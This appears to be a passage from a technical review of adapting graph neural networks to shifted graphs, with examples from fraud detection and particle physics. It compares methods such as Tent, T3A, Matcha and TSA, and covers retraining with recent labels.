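Pair-Align did well on papers split by country, the kind of data its developers had tested it on, but performed close to chance on Twitch. A2GNN beat it in every row of the table without estimating any class-to-class weights. SimGDA's figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the table appears to show the best of its 14 variants for each task.

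### Adapting without the training data

StruRW and Pair-Align both use the training graph, which may no longer be available. Hsu and colleagues give the example of fraud detection, where privacy rules can prevent access to the original transactions. Test-time adaptation changes a trained network using only the new, unlabelled graph.

Several of these methods were first developed for images. Tent adjusts a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. T3A uses the network's own predictions on the new data to compute a typical representation for each class, then assigns each item to the class whose typical representation is closest. Both mainly move the boundary between classes.

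Bao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Matcha*, explain why retraining only the classifier does little to correct for a change in how nodes are connected. They divide the lost accuracy into a part that a new classifier could recover from the same representations and a part that it could not. In a block model with two equal-sized classes, a new classifier could recover all the accuracy lost to a moderate feature shift, but none of the accuracy lost to a fall in homophily or in the number of neighbours, as long as same-class links remain in the majority.

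The representations themselves therefore have to change. Bao and colleagues adjust how much weight the network gives to the neighbours' mean relative to the node's own features. Their best weight is $d(2h-1)$ for a node with $d$ neighbours, a share $h$ of them in its own class. With ten neighbours, the weight is 8 at $h = 0.9$, 2 at $h = 0.6$ and −8 at $h = 0.1$. In the running example with means of ±1, a network that keeps the weight of 8 after $h$ falls to 0.6 has an error of 24 per cent. Changing the weight to 2 lowers the error to 14.7 per cent, slightly below the 15.9 per cent from using the node's own feature alone.

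Without labels, the new $h$ is unknown. Matcha therefore groups nodes by predicted class and looks for the weight that minimises the variance within the groups divided by the total variance of the representations. A network can improve its score on Tent's criterion by scaling up all its representations, which makes predictions more confident without separating the classes any better. Matcha's ratio stays the same under such scaling. The table compares the accuracy of the two methods in per cent.

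| Change between training and new graph | No adaptation | Tent | Matcha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block model, same-label share 0.8 → 0.2 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 89.7 |
| Block model, 10 neighbours → 2 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.6 |
| Syn-Cora (citations), same-label share 0.8 → 0.2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 79.0 |
| Syn-Products (purchases), same-label share 0.8 → 0.2 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 69.8 |
| Twitch-E, some same-label edges deleted | 56.2 | 58.5 | 56.8 |
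| OGB-Arxiv, some same-label edges deleted | 41.1 | 34.5 | 41.7 |

Matcha gained much where homophily reversed, but less than one point on the last two graphs. Each round of adaptation adds 11.9 per cent to the computing time of ordinary inference. Two other graph methods, GTrans and SOGA, add 486 and 247 per cent respectively.

The loss is poorly suited to a rare class. Suppose a feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the class means are two units apart. The correct grouping has a loss of 0.5 when the classes are equal in size, but 0.99 when one class makes up 0.3 per cent of nodes, because separating so few nodes hardly reduces the spread within groups. Splitting the majority class in half at its mean would give a lower loss, about 0.36. Bao and colleagues' theory and block-model tests use equal classes, where this problem doesn't arise.

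Hsu and colleagues' method, TSA, keeps the trained weights and reweights the new graph's edges. Each edge weight is the inverse of Pair-Align's ratio, with old neighbour proportions divided by new ones, so that the new neighbourhoods resemble those the network learned from. From training, TSA needs only the network and a small table of the old proportions. It also learns how much weight to give the neighbours' mean at each layer, depending on the number of neighbours, and then moves the decision boundary with a method such as Tent or T3A.

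On real data, the boundary adjustment often contributed most. For the network trained on American papers and tested on Chinese ones, accuracy was 31.9 per cent without adaptation, 41.5 with T3A alone and 41.7 with TSA added. Removing the edge weights lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on synthetic graphs, but by at most 1.4 points on two further tests with papers by country. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the stored proportions with equal ones, accuracy on Chinese papers fell only from 41.7 to 41.6 per cent. They present this as evidence of robustness, but it also suggests that the stored proportions contributed very little there. TSA helped more in particle physics. When the background grew from 30 to 140 collisions, F1 was 30.3 with T3A alone and 37.3 with TSA added.

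Reweighting can't correct the average for nodes that have no neighbours of a rare class. In the example of the falling illicit share, TSA would multiply the weights of an illicit payment's illicit neighbours by 19 and those of its licit neighbours by 0.45. But 74 per cent of illicit payments with ten neighbours no longer have any illicit neighbour, so their average is entirely licit whatever the weights are.

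### When the predicted labels are wrong

All these methods rely on the network's own predictions on the new graph, and those predictions are worst for the class that most needs correction. In the same example, a classifier that uses both the payment's own feature and its neighbours' mean catches 28 per cent of illicit payments after the shift, and only about 4 per cent of the payments it flags are illicit. Suppose it flags a licit payment and one of that payment's ten neighbours. TSA would then give the flagged neighbour 83 per cent of the weight in the average. If that neighbour is also licit, the correction makes the first error harder to undo.

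Hsu and colleagues found that on synthetic graphs, edge weights assigned from the true labels gave near-perfect accuracy, while weights assigned from predicted labels did far worse, especially for nodes whose predictions were uncertain. TSA therefore reweights an edge only when the network is confident about both ends. This filters out many bad weights, but it doesn't catch an illicit payment that the network confidently misclassifies as licit because all its neighbours are licit.

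They also tested training classes that were highly imbalanced instead of forming well-separated clusters. Both columns of the table show accuracy in per cent on the same new graph.

| Method | Well-separated training classes | Highly imbalanced training classes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.7 | 64.4 |
| GTrans | 86.7 | 62.3 |
| HomoTTT | 85.1 | 60.4 |
| SOGA | 86.1 | 60.1 |
| TSA with T3A | 90.0 | 75.0 |

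GTrans, HomoTTT and SOGA all improved the network trained on well-separated classes and made the other one worse. HomoTTT and SOGA also assume that neighbours tend to share a label, so they are a doubtful choice for most fraud graphs.

Tent failed most severely. When the background fell from 140 collisions to 30, it reached an F1 of only 0.04, compared with 57.5 without adaptation, and correctly identified almost no particles from the main collision. Those particles were very rare in training, and a method that makes every uncertain prediction more confident can push nearly all of them into the majority class. TSA combined with Tent reached only 6.1. T3A, which compares distances to typical representations, reached 54.8, still below the unadapted network. An operator without labels would have had little warning, because confidence, which Tent optimises, improves as the predictions collapse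 into one class.

### Retraining on recent labels

True labels from after the shift avoid the problem of unreliable predictions, but the main difficulty is finding enough rare cases. If 11.6 per cent of payments are illicit, investigators have to check about 170 randomly chosen payments to find 20 illicit ones. At 0.3 per cent, they have to check about 6,700. Checking only the payments that the old graph-free classifier flags would cut this to about 1,300, but the fraud found would resemble the old kind, and a network trained on it would learn little about any new kind. The labels may also arrive after the pattern has changed again. Weber and colleagues' forest, retrained after every time step, still missed the new illicit transactions in the Bitcoin data.

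With enough labels, retraining the whole network may be unnecessary. In the example, moving only the threshold lets the classifier with both inputs catch 67 per cent of illicit payments at a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent. Refitting the weights on the two inputs as well raises this to about 84 per cent. A classifier that uses only the payment's own feature also catches 84 per cent, so even the best retraining only matches a model that ignores the graph. Retraining can't do better because the neighbours in the new graph are nearly uninformative.

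Computing requirements are harder to compare. Hsu and colleagues say retraining on the original data is often infeasible because of computation and privacy, but they do not report how much computation it takes. Full retraining does not guarantee success either, since the networks that Park retrained before every snapshot still did worse than a method built for nodes that change class.

A small number of labels can also show whether the neighbours are still worth using. Investigators who have confirmed 20 illicit payments with ten neighbours each could label those 200 neighbours and estimate the illicit share among them. If the true share were 57 per cent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall to 3 per cent would be easy to detect. An average Bitcoin transaction has only 2.3 neighbours, which would leave 46 to label and raise the standard error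 to about 7 points, still small enough to detect a fall of that size.
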